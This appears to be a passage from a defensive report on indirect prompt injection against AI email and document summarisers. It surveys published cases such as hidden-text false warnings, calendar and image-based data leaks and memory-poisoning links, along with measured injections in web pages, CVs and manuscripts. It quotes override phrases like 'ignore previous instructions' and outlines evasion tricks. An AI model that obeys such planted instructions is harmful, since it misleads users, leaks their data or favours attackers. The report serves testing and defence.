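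A test that checked only for a warning would have counted this as a successful defence. The sandbox log has to record the order of events, and the suite should count the attack as successful if any code from the email runs before the warning.

### Calendar entries and lasting memories

A payload can also leak data through a tool that the assistant legitimately uses. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack, found by the security firm Miggo, that placed the payload in the description of a calendar invitation. The payload stayed inactive until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then summarised the day's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless reply. In many company calendars, the attacker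 could see the new event and read the summary.

Google has fixed the flaw. Testers could have detected it by comparing the calendar before and after asking about the schedule, which would have revealed the extra event. AgentDojo checks its simulated services in the same way. Testers would have had to ask about the schedule because delivering the invitation alone did not trigger the attack. A recording server would have shown nothing, since no data went from Google's calendar to an unknown server.

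The security firm Varonis found a set of flaws in Microsoft Copilot, called CoSnitch, that mainly affected the version for private users. The main attack began with a malicious link. ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft Copilot svela l'input segreto che ha permesso di violarlo* reports a further flaw, in which a web page prepared by an attacker could place instructions in Copilot's memory and influence later conversations. Changing the password did not automatically remove these instructions. A sandbox test that continued into a second conversation could have revealed this flaw. Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on 18 August 2026, and Varonis found no evidence of real attacks.

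Other attacks on Copilot steal similar data but fall outside the testing of summaries. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes one that steals emails and security codes after a single click. A suite of poisoned documents would not cover this attack unless testers added malicious links as a separate attack route.

### The cases by pipeline stage

| Stage that failed | Product and carrier | Harm | Dates and response | Test that could have found it |
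|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction and model call | Gemini in Gmail; hidden text in an email | False security warning in the summary | Disclosed February 2025, published July 2025; Google strengthened defences | Fixed suite with hidden text and forged authority |
| Model call | Copilot in Outlook and Teams; email body | Phishing message in the summary | Published March 2026 | The same suite in every place that offers summaries |
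| Model call and filters | Apple's on-device model; text from an app | Output chosen by the attacker | Reported October 2025; hardened in the 26.4 updates | Adaptive attacks with the filters on |
| Rendering | EchoLeak in Copilot; email | Leak of data from Copilot's context | Reported January 2025; fixed by June 2025 | Canaries, the real client and a recording server |
| Rendering and background services | ReLeak in Copilot, image and document routes; email | Leak through Microsoft's own services | Reported July to August 2026; patched November 2026 | The same, with the real services and longer recording |
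| Tool call | Gemini with Calendar; invitation | Private meetings copied to a visible event | Published January 2026; fixed | Comparison of the calendar before and after |
| Tool call | Manus with Gmail; email | Code from the email ran on the server | Patched | Log of whether code runs before the warning |
| Memory | CoSnitch in Copilot; web page | Instructions persist into later conversations | Fixed August 2026 | Second conversation with the memory intact |
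| Runtime isolation | ChatMate in Copilot; uploaded document | Attacker can question the victim's Copilot | Reported February 2026; fixed April 2026 | Penetration test of the code environment |
| Runtime isolation | ReLeak in Copilot, code route; email | Leak straight to an outside server | Reported July to August 2026; patched September 2026 | Attempts to reach the network from inside |

### How bug reports distort the picture

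Five of these nine cases concern Copilot (ReLeak takes up two rows). Copilot attracts researchers because it can reach a great deal of company data, and Microsoft has paid well for at least one of the findings. Researchers also return to products they know, as the EchoLeak team did. The count is therefore not good evidence that Copilot is more vulnerable than its rivals. A summariser with few users and no bounty programme may have no published faults because nobody has looked for them.

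The reports also cover some harms more than others. Researchers have good reason to look for leaks, because a secret arriving at an outside server is clear proof. An omission can't be clearly proved without a clean baseline, and none of the nine product reports documents an omission. Severity ratings may add to the imbalance. 0DIN rated the false Gemini warning as medium, while the two code-sandbox flaws scored 8.6 and 8.8 on a different scale, where both count as high.

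Reports mostly omit failed attempts, so an account of one working email doesn't show whether the payload works every time or worked once in 500 tries. Mynavi News mentions that Copilot sometimes refused, and RSAC gives a rate, but neither finding would apply to another product or attacker.

Researchers usually publish a fault only after the vendor has fixed it. This protects users, but the public record therefore consists largely of fixed faults and omits unrepaired ones. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the work, because once a vendor has fixed a fault on its own servers, no old version remains to test. Most of these researchers work for security firms with products to sell, and headlines can overstate their findings. TechRadar's headline on ReLeak refers to hackers and a campaign, although according to the article, researchers found no evidence of real attacks.

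A statement that nobody exploited a flaw deserves more weight from Microsoft or Google, which hold the logs of their own services, than from Cato or RSAC, which can report only what they have noticed. But those logs are better for detecting leaks than false summaries, because a request to an unfamiliar server stands out, or can at least be searched for once the method is known. If Gemini showed someone a false warning and that person called the number in it, the attack continued on a phone line that Google does not monitor.

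## Injected instructions found in circulation

Researchers manipulated Gmail's and Copilot's summaries to show that it was possible. Other teams have searched for instructions that people planted for their own purposes in web pages, CVs, manuscripts, links and emails. Most of what they found is crude, and few of the teams tested whether it worked.

### Web pages

The two largest searches used Common Crawl, a public archive that saves billions of web pages a month. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched about half of the archive for October 2025, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). It looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. Removing tutorials, news stories and code examples left 12,075 instructions, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about 8 pages per million addresses searched, and 11 in every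 million hosts.

Site operators had planted 81 per cent of the 12,075 instructions on their own sites. More than 5,400 of these were in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of the page, so they would never reach a summariser that receives only the page's text. Only 220 of the 12,075 were in visitors' comments and forum posts, through which a stranger can attack the readers of somebody else's site. The researchers also added instructions found through two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. Just 54 templates covered 95 per cent of this larger set. The template on the most pages is an order to return random numbers.

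In April 2026, Google described a scan for injected instructions. It searched monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages for common phrases, had its Gemini model judge the matches and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many were in articles about prompt injection. The genuine instructions included pranks and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away, one of which lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A few would have stolen data or deleted files, but Google thought these were mostly experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

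Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026 but gives no absolute count, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also vary in size, so part of the increase may reflect a larger snapshot, unless Google corrected for this.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, draws on the firm's own monitoring data. It is more useful as a catalogue of techniques than as a measure of how common they are. One page advertising military glasses contained 24 injection attempts, apparently meant to make an automated reviewer approve a fraudulent advertisement. The attackers repeated the same demand in transparent text, encoded attributes and several languages, so that one version might get through if others failed. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed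 case of this kind of attack working on a deployed advertisement checker. It rates severity by the attacker's intent, so a hidden comment telling an AI agent to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it.

### Hidden text in CVs

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement for a single kind of document in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ. Their main detector uses simple rules to find text that is tiny, matches the background or leaves almost no visible ink. GPT-5 then classifies each excerpt as an attempt at manipulation or an accident of formatting. The detector flagged 2,030 CVs across two datasets, 1.19 per cent of one and 0.91 per cent of the other.

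Over 90 per cent of the flagged CVs contained only hidden skills, work experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues call this "data injection", though without an instruction it is not strictly indirect prompt injection. Instructions such as "Hire Me" appeared in 9.5 per cent of the flagged CVs in one dataset and 4.3 per cent in the other, a total of roughly 139 CVs, or one in 1,400.

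Hidden keywords also predate screening by language models. The rate was between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from 2019 to 2023, when applicants were presumably trying to fool ordinary keyword searches. It rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, then fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025, close to its earlier level, although the paper's abstract mentions a noticeable increase over the past one to two years.

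Zhang and colleagues describe their 1 per cent as a conservative lower bound, but their own checks only partly support this. On a subset of 62,029 CVs, the detector flagged 793, and they estimate that about 110 of these were false alarms. A second detector, which compares an image of each page with the extracted text, found only 41 genuine cases that the first had missed. On this evidence, the count is slightly too high. However, they checked only 100 of the 61,151 CVs that neither detector had flagged. They found no hidden text in those 100, but this is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent among the unflagged CVs, or about 1,800 further cases, so the real total could be several times higher.

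General-purpose detectors did badly on these documents. In a set of 10,000 CVs, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text, Prompt Guard caught only 5 of those with hidden text. DataSentinel caught 87 but flagged more than 90 per cent of all the CVs. A hidden list of programming languages is worded like any other, so a classifier that is given only the text has little basis for telling them apart.

The study didn't test whether the hidden text helped anyone get an interview. Zhang and colleagues suggest that invented qualifications may work more reliably than commands, because many screening systems first sort a CV into fields for skills and experience. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which injected self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it. The advantage collapsed once many candidates used it.

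### Prompts hidden in manuscripts

In mid-2025, hidden prompts turned up in manuscripts on arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The prompts were aimed at reviewers who let a language model write their reviews. Search Engine Journal reports that Nikkei Asia found them in papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, and that a later commentary by Zhicheng Lin identified 18 manuscripts. One author claimed that the prompts were traps for reviewers who used AI. Lin rejected this because the prompts asked for good reviews, which would be unnecessary in a trap.

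Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, tested one of these prompts, which ordered the model to ignore its instructions, write only a positive review and not highlight any negatives. They asked GPT-4o to review two papers that a conference had rejected and rate them out of 10, five times without the hidden prompt and five times with it. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. GPT-4o still listed weaknesses in both.

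The test was very small, with two papers and one model, and the ratings were already 8 without the injection, so they had little room to rise. A reader who saw only the poisoned review might have thought the attack had succeeded, since it gave a rejected paper 8 out of 10. The request to leave out the negatives is a better test because there were plenty to leave out, and it failed.

Other prompts work much better than those found in circulation. Collu and colleagues wrote their own, with tags designed to draw the model's attention, and generally succeeded in misleading GPT-4o on 26 rejected papers. Search Engine Journal describes a 2026 study by Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin, in which hidden instructions to make a review more positive succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time on ChatGPT and Gemini. A model that resists a prompt found in circulation may therefore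 still follow one worded differently. The discovery of 18 manuscripts containing circulated prompts also doesn't show that 18 reviews were affected.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Some websites offer a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that companies were using these buttons to promote themselves. Its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that 31 companies were using to try to influence an assistant's memory. A typical prompt contained a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

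Suppose the clerk at the furniture maker reads an article about timber prices on a wholesaler's website and clicks the button. The link contains the whole request, including an instruction for her assistant to treat the wholesaler as an authority on timber. The article may contain no hidden instructions and the summary may be accurate, but when she asks the assistant to suggest a supplier weeks later, it may favour the wholesaler.

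This differs from an injection in a document because the instruction arrives as part of the user's own request. Marking the web page as untrusted gives no protection, since the assistant has every reason to treat the request as the user's. Scanning the page would not help either.

All 31 companies were real businesses, not criminal groups, and free software for making the buttons was available. Microsoft does not report how many links it reviewed or how many people clicked, so readers can't calculate a rate from its figures. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

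### Phishing emails with two targets

The email campaign that Barracuda described in October 2026 is the closest to the clerk's case. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the message looked like internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment, with the password in the body. Encryption makes the attachment hard for a mail filter to inspect. If a recipient overlooked the email, a hidden instruction could make their AI assistant's summary describe it as legitimate or urgent.

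Barracuda sells email security, so it benefits when customers take this threat seriously. It did not say how widespread the campaign was, and its article mentions no test of whether any assistant followed the injected instructions. Darktrace, another security vendor, wrote in May that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims so far (*Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*, 2026). A vendor has little reason to understate this number, but the count may omit people who never find out why they were misled by a false summary.

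Barracuda's much larger figure covers emails whose hidden text is meant to fool the mail filter, not to instruct a summariser. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that the firm identified more than a million phishing emails containing such text, which is itself harmless. Cyber Daily describes hidden stories and project notes intended to outweigh suspicious words such as "urgent". Counting every email with invisible text as a prompt injection would therefore greatly overestimate the problem. The hidden text could still affect a summary by accident if the converter keeps it and the model summarises it as part of the message.

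None of these sources gives the share of ordinary emails that contain a payload, so the earlier assumption of 100 in a million remains untested. The rates for web pages and CVs are poor substitutes, because Common Crawl contains no private mail and job applicants have an unusually direct motive to insert a payload.

### What the searches could not find

Each search mostly found the kind of thing it was designed to look for:

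| Search | What the researchers looked for | What the finds have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | Known injection phrases | 99 per cent directly order the model to abandon its task |
| CVs, Zhang and colleagues | Text that a person cannot see | All are hidden, and over 90 per cent contain no instruction |
| Links, Microsoft | Prompts aimed at an assistant's memory | All ask the assistant to remember or keep trusting a source |

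The first two rows show that Zhang and colleagues would have missed over 90 per cent of what they found if they had searched only for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They might then have concluded that applicants mainly gave orders to the model.

A trend in detections, like Google's 32 per cent, may be a poor guide to the trend in attacks. Suppose 1,000 web pages try to mislead summarisers, 100 with a well-known phrase and 900 with a plausible falsehood in visible text. A phrase search that catches 90 per cent of the first kind and none of the second would find 90 pages. If a year later there are 80 pages of the first kind and 2,000 of the second, the same search would find 72. Detections would have fallen by a fifth while the number of attacks had more than doubled.

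Attackers can also evade a phrase search. Collu and colleagues made their prompts harder to find by splitting keywords and replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, and the prompts still worked. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text would expose many of these tricks, whatever the wording. It would miss a false claim in the visible text, such as a forged message about a supplier's bank details. Someone would have to check those details against the firm's supplier records or telephone the supplier.

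### Turning finds into test cases

Injected instructions found in circulation are a good source of carriers and hiding methods, but their goals often need changing. Unit 42 found a page with an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Testing a summariser on this shows little about whether it would report a false account number. The integrator can keep the original as a quick regression test and add a version with the same phrasing and hiding place that tries to get the false account number reported. The manuscript prompt needs less change because its request not to highlight any negatives is already an omission attack, and it could easily be adapted to target the supplier's warning.

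The suite should have a few cases for each template rather than one for each page where it appeared. Otherwise, the instruction to return random numbers would make up 23 per cent of a suite built from the 15,387 instances found on the web. It would also be sensible to reproduce each published attack before cataloguing it, as Google Workspace does.

The false alarms can be added to the suite's set of clean documents that look suspicious. Unit 42's article, for example, opens with a note telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. Google found site owners who asked AI systems to add helpful context to summaries, and it classed these requests as benign. The integrator has to decide beforehand how to score a summariser that complies with such requests. A separate score seems best, because a model that adds a useful note at a stranger's request might add a harmful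 one just as readily.

Hidden keywords need their own scoring rule because they contain no instruction to obey. In the CV case, the attack succeeds if the summary lists a skill for the candidate that is not on the visible page. Microsoft's buttons need the sandbox test with a second session, but the tester starts by opening a link instead of delivering a document.

Results for injected instructions found in circulation should be reported separately from results for attacks the integrator wrote, because a product can resist everything in circulation and still repeat a forged message. The searches returned no examples of forged messages in email threads, so the integrator has to write them, as Forcepoint did.

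## How integrators should harden a summarisation pipeline

An integrator can limit the harm from the supplier email at five points: when the pipeline extracts the text, builds the prompt, calls the model and displays the summary, and when somebody makes a payment. Microsoft (2025) calls a control deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail. Probabilistic controls, such as detectors and warnings in the prompt, only make an attack less likely to succeed. David C advises developers to concentrate on deterministic controls and to assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow.

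### Extracting only what the clerk can see

The converter should read the version of the email that the clerk's mail program displays, because many emails contain both an HTML and a plain-text version, and an attacker can write different words in each. It should then drop text that is tiny, transparent, off the screen or the same colour as its background. Figueroa recommends removing white text and text of zero size, but a rule based only on text colour would also delete a white heading on a dark blue banner. The converter therefore has to render each email in a browser engine, which takes longer than stripping tags. The engine should have no network access, or it will load the sender's tracking images.

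Invisible characters need their own filter. Android Authority describes a demonstration in which an invisible instruction made Gemini recommend a malicious site as a place to buy a discounted phone. Deleting every zero-width character would damage legitimate text, because Persian spelling and many emoji depend on some of them. The integrator can keep these characters where the writing system or emoji requires them and delete the rest.

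A difference between the displayed and extracted text is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove an attack. Newsletters often hide a line of preview text for the inbox list, and many phishing emails hide stories meant only for the mail filter. It is better to drop the hidden text, record how much there was, and raise an alert only if it contains something like an account number or a note to an AI system.

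Image descriptions are harder to handle because most are legitimate. A supplier might send its price list as a picture and repeat the prices in the description. A pipeline that drops the description loses those prices, but keeping it gives an attacker a place to put text that most readers never see. The description is also part of the message for blind readers, who hear it through a screen reader. One compromise is to extract the words in the picture with character recognition and pass on the description as a short, labelled field. The summariser could use that field to explain what the picture shows, but not as a source for amounts or account details. Character recognition takes time and will sometimes misread a price.

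These measures should keep the white sentence below the signature from reaching the model, but they will not block a forged statement in ordinary black type or anything the sender has added to the quoted history.

### Marking the thread as untrusted

Microsoft describes three versions of Spotlighting, its method of marking untrusted text. Delimiting puts a random marker before and after the document. The marker has to be random because an attacker who can guess it can close the document early and continue in what looks like the integrator's own text. Datamarking puts a special character between all the document's words. Encoding converts the whole text into Base64 or a similar code, which the model has to decode.

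Marking untrusted text adds little overhead, although encoding it lengthens the prompt and requires a model that decodes reliably. Marking alone gives weak protection. In Pandey and Bhujang's security-log tests, labelling the fields as untrusted reduced the average success rate of attacks on summaries only from 38 to 31 per cent, and delimiters gave little protection to the long email threads in LongPIBench.

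Figueroa also suggests instructing the model to ignore visually hidden content. This can't work if the converter has already removed the styling, because the text the model receives no longer shows which words were hidden.

### Calling a model that has nothing to leak

The model that reads the thread should receive only the thread and the request. The standing instructions should contain no passwords or keys, and the model should have no tools and no access to the rest of the mailbox. A product that only summarises loses almost nothing from this isolation.

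When a model summarises all unread mail in one prompt, an attacker's email can alter what the digest reports about other threads. Integrators can prevent this by summarising each thread in a separate call and joining the results with ordinary software. This takes more model calls, and the model can no longer detect that two threads concern the same invoice.

The ban on memory writes should cover the user's request as well as the document, because the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found put memory instructions in the request itself. If the clerk can ask follow-up questions, the model should also answer those without access to tools, since the payload may still be in the conversation.

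A model under all these restrictions can still write a false account number.

### Displaying the summary

A summary doesn't need images, so the product should not load any. A list of approved image addresses is weaker than a complete ban, because one of the ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot sent its data through Microsoft's own search engine. The product can also show only links that already appear in the visible thread, unaltered and with the full address shown. This is less convenient for users, and it doesn't block a malicious link that the sender placed in plain view.

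Figueroa recommends scanning summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, to stop the kind of false password warning that Gemini produced. Suppliers' emails often contain phone numbers, so this would delay many legitimate summaries. A more practical approach is to reserve one place on the screen for the product's own security alerts and put every summary in a frame that names the email's sender. This makes the alerts difficult to imitate, although some users will overlook the frame.

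Requiring quotations gives stronger protection. For every statement about money, bank details or deadlines, the model must quote the exact words it relies on from the thread, and ordinary software then searches for those words in the visible text. If a statement relies on the hidden sentence because it got through the converter, the search finds nothing and the software removes the statement. The search needs its own copy of the visible text, for instance from a screenshot, because otherwise one fault in the converter would defeat both checks. When the words appear, the summary links to them, so the clerk can see that the new account number comes from the latest message and not from the supplier's earlier ones. Pandey and Bhujang similarly recommend, for security logs, that a model cite the fields behind any verdict of "benign", but they did not test this.

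Checking quotations does not detect omissions. For a few important subjects, the integrator can have ordinary software search the thread and add a line of its own, such as "Messages 3 and 40 mention bank details", with links to both. A payload cannot suppress this line because no model writes it, but the search finds only the subjects and phrasings that somebody anticipated.

### Confirming payments outside the summary

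The last check happens in the accounting software or at the bank, which the integrator may not control. The confirmation screen should take the payee's account number from the firm's supplier records, because if it repeated the number from a manipulated summary, the clerk would only see the same false number again. If the account number in the summary differs from the one on record, a second person should call the supplier on a phone number the firm already had. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Barracuda also recommends human approval for payments and for changes to vendors' details.

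The call takes a few minutes and is needed only when an account changes, so staff are less likely to make it without thinking than to click through a prompt that appears for every payment. It also works against the forged message in black type, which passes every earlier control. The call fails if an attacker has already changed the telephone number in the supplier records, so a change to that number needs the same check.

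### The release gate

A release gate is a set of tests that a new version must pass before users receive it. Microsoft states that it catches regressions whenever it changes Copilot's prompt, model or orchestration, though this statement is about unsupported answers, not injection. A summariser needs the same checks whenever its text extractor changes, which may happen through a software library update alone.

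| What has changed | What to run before release |
|---|---|
| Text extractor | Markers in every hiding place, the fixed suite, and clean threads to check for lost content |
| Standing instructions or delimiters | The fixed suite, clean threads and a short adaptive test |
| Model or model version | All suites, held-out attacks and a full adaptive test |
| Display or link rules | Sandbox runs with canaries, the real mail program and a recording server |
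| New tool, data source or memory | Everything above, and attempts to break out of the isolation |

The engineers who tune the defences should see only the score on the held-out attacks, not the attacks themselves. Once they have examined a case to find out why it failed, it belongs in the regular suite and someone has to replace it with a new held-out case. For the adaptive test, the integrator can set a budget, such as 500 attempts for each of the attacker's goals, and let the testers read every summary. Successful teams needed close to that many submissions on average against the judge model in Microsoft's email competition. A summariser that writes free text will probably fail some of these tests, so the number of attempts before the first successful attack is more useful than a pass or fail.

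None of David C, Google or Microsoft suggests thresholds, so integrators have to choose their own. They should set a separate limit for each harm, because a single overall score would let good results on one harm hide bad results on another. For leaks and unauthorised actions, the limit should be zero in every test, fixed or adaptive. A pure summariser has no legitimate way to send data or act, so even one successful attack reveals a fault in the design.

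For false content and omissions, the limit can be a rate, measured above the clean baseline and stated as an upper bound. Suppose the integrator accepts at most 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence on the fixed suite, and the clean baseline is zero. With 1,000 independent documents, four successful attacks would pass, with an upper bound of about 0.9 per cent, but a fifth would raise the bound slightly above 1 per cent and fail the test. False content and omissions should meet the limit separately, because omissions are harder to catch later.

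The gate also has to limit the false alarms and loss of summary quality that the defences cause. If a service summarises a million emails a day and has staff to review 100 false alarms a day, it can accept a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 clean emails without a false alarm. For quality, the limit might be a drop of one percentage point in the share of required facts that summaries of clean threads include. Without this limit, a team could pass the security tests by making the summaries too short to be useful.

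Someone will eventually want to release a version that has failed a test. Nobody should be able to waive a failure involving a leak or an unauthorised action. For a failure on false content, the head of security and the executive who answers for the product's losses could jointly sign a waiver with a written reason and an expiry date. The product manager alone can waive a limit on false alarms or quality, since those failures annoy users but don't help an attacker. An exception makes sense if the version in use has a worse fault than the new one, because blocking the release would prolong the greater danger.

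### After release

David C recommends logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. For an email summariser, full logs are a second copy of people's private correspondence, so the integrator should restrict access to them and delete them after a short period. The integrator can get much of the warning from counts of blocked images, removed links, quotations that the software could not find, and hidden text by sender, which contain no private text.

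An attacker who rehearses on a private account leaves a trace in the integrator's logs. For example, a new account that sends itself 300 variants of one email and summarises each is easy to notice. The integrator can also run a few poisoned test threads through the live product every hour to detect unannounced changes to the model or converter. Neither method detects an individual false summary, so the integrator depends on users to report those.

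When somebody finds a working attack, changing a setting is faster than retraining a model. According to Gavish, Google's central configuration can block a text pattern and also controls user confirmation, the cleaning of web addresses and the permitted sequences of tool calls. David C is wary of blocking known phrases because an attacker can reword a payload in endless ways. Such a block is still useful for the days until a proper repair is ready. Turning off summaries for one type of carrier, such as PDF attachments, is a more reliable temporary measure, though every user loses those summaries. Some settings take longer to apply than others, and Microsoft warns that changes to customers' data-protection policies for Copilot can take up to four hours.

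To allow a rollback, the integrator has to keep the old model version, instructions, converter and display rules together, because a mixture of old and new parts would be untested. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the fallback is to show no summary. Staff also need to delete the stored summaries and notes that the faulty version wrote, since restoring the software doesn't remove them.

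Bug bounties bring in attacks that staff would not think of, but the rules may exclude the main harm a summariser can do. The security firm HiddenLayer reported to Google that hidden text could make Gemini for Workspace display any message an attacker wanted, and Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". According to Android Authority, Google also declined to treat the invisible instruction about the phone as a security bug. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, and gives data leaks and unintended actions as examples. It is unclear whether a false account number in a summary would qualify.

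An integrator that wants reports of false summaries should explicitly offer to pay for them. To filter out reports of ordinary model errors, it can ask for the poisoned email, a clean copy and the summaries from ten runs on each.

### Who is responsible for which control

Three firms may be involved in producing one summary. The model supplier trains the model and can make it more resistant to malicious instructions. It should publish attack results with the number of attempts, announce changes in advance and keep old versions available long enough for customers to run their release gates. The platform firm, which runs the mail service or operating system, can filter incoming mail, limit permissions and switch off a feature for all users at once. The third-party app developer decides what text reaches the model, which tools the model has and how the summary appears, so only the developer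 can test the finished app.

Integrators have to act on the warnings of any detector they buy. When Microsoft's Prompt Shields flags a document, for example, the application that called it has to block the document or respond in some other way. Logging the verdict and summarising the text anyway gives no protection. Some developers also depend on parts they cannot change, such as the filters around Apple's on-device model. If one of these parts has a fault, the developer can withdraw the affected feature until the platform firm fixes the fault, and should have a switch ready for this.

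Customers are also responsible for some of the hardening. The supplier's email might arrive in a shared accounts mailbox that several of the clerk's colleagues can open. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) notes that Copilot can read any shared mailbox the user can access, and concludes that shared mailboxes that receive outside mail should be licensed for the same protection as personal ones.

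### What Google and Microsoft publish, and what outsiders have checked

Both companies describe their defences as layers. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists five, in addition to the training of the Gemini model itself. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and Gemini may then block its answer, leave out the harmful part or answer normally. Google surrounds the content with reminders for the model to keep to the user's task. A filter stops external images from loading and replaces suspicious links with a notice. Gemini asks for confirmation before risky operations, such as deleting a calendar event. Finally, users see a notice when a defence has stopped something.

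Microsoft groups its measures by whether they prevent injection, detect it or limit its impact. Spotlighting belongs to the first group and Prompt Shields to the second. To limit impact, Microsoft blocks known ways of sending data out and requires the user to approve actions such as sending an email. In 2026 it added a layer in front of the mailbox. According to Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), its mail filter Defender treats an email with an injected instruction as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it before Copilot can read it. The filter went into preview in July and is on by default for customers with the more expensive licences. A false alarm here does more harm than one in the summariser, because the clerk loses the whole email until an administrator releases it. Microsoft gives no error rates.

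Outside evidence covers only some of these layers. The security firm Tenable saw several of Google's output controls working, as Gemini sent links through a Google address, cut off suspicious answers and sometimes refused to respond. Tenable then looked for a way to send data out that these controls did not cover. Its *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that the tool Gemini uses to fetch web pages could send a user's saved information and location to an attacker without asking for confirmation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* adds that Gemini's "Show thinking" feature revealed its internal browsing commands, which helped Tenable write the payload. Google has fixed the flaw.

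Microsoft credits the researcher Johann Rehberger with reporting that Markdown images could leak data. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, dates Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat to May 2023. Two years later, the EchoLeak attack leaked data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through an image address. Willison notes that the attack's first step was to get past Microsoft's injection classifier.

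| Layer | What the companies state | What outsiders have found |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Google's classifiers and Microsoft's Prompt Shields find malicious instructions | EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier, and 60 per cent of competing teams beat Prompt Shield on the hardest level |
| Prompt | Google adds reminders, Microsoft uses Spotlighting | 53 per cent of teams beat Spotlighting on the same level |
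| Display | Both block images and some links | Tenable saw Google's limits working; EchoLeak and ReLeak got round Microsoft's |
| Approval | Both ask the user before risky actions | A malicious invitation still led Gemini to create a calendar event |

The table over-represents failures, as do the bug reports it draws on, and the flaws it mentions in released products are now fixed. Microsoft paid an outside firm, Casaba Security, to test nine versions of Copilot and says it resolved the findings. Neither Microsoft's account of the test nor Google's documents give success rates, so readers cannot use them to judge which company's summaries are safer.

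Google's engineers may trust detection less than Google's list of layers suggests. A conference summary of Lidzborski's (2026) talk, *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed*, calls reactive filtering "fundamentally futile" and emphasises preparing the input, hardening the context, fixed rules for actions and cleaning the output. The wording may not be Lidzborski's own.

Both companies acknowledge that layers also have drawbacks. Google warns administrators that its protections might affect how Gemini works for users. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists delay, false alarms, added complexity and the need to adapt the combination of defences to each system. Because of that last drawback, a small developer has reason not to copy either company's full set. An app that only summarises has no tool calls to analyse, so its developer would do better to work on the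 converter and display.

### Guidance and law

Most official guidance on prompt injection is voluntary. David C's article for the NCSC is advice, and its steps follow TS 104 223, a standard from the European body ETSI that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. He warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and wants risk owners to understand that some risk will remain. NIST's taxonomy provides shared terms for attacks and mitigations but imposes no duty on private firms. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. TechInformed notes OWASP's point that an injection need not be visible to people if the model can read it. Integrators can use all of these sources to plan their tests, and customers can write any of them into a contract.

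Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding only for high-risk systems. It requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. It also mentions inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, a description that fits indirect prompt injection, although the article doesn't use the term.

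An ordinary email summariser is not high-risk under the Act, which classifies systems mainly by their purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. An attack on a summariser doesn't change its purpose, although Figueroa suggests that attacks like the one on Gemini might bring high-risk obligations under Annex III. A tool that summarises CVs to help an employer choose between applicants does fall under a listed use. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human decision, but not those that profile people, and summarising a candidate's abilities may well count as profiling. An integrator selling to recruiters should therefore plan for Article 15.

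An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already requires appropriate security for personal data. Most email contains such data, so a summariser that leaks a thread could breach the GDPR whether or not the AI Act covers the product. The security requirement applies less clearly to a false account number in a summary, since no data need leave the firm.

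### Whether to summarise strangers' email by default

David C advises keeping language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, which suggests that products should not automatically summarise text from strangers. The clerk could have read the last email without a summary. If the product writes one unasked, a sentence she could not have seen in the email reaches her as though her own software had written it.

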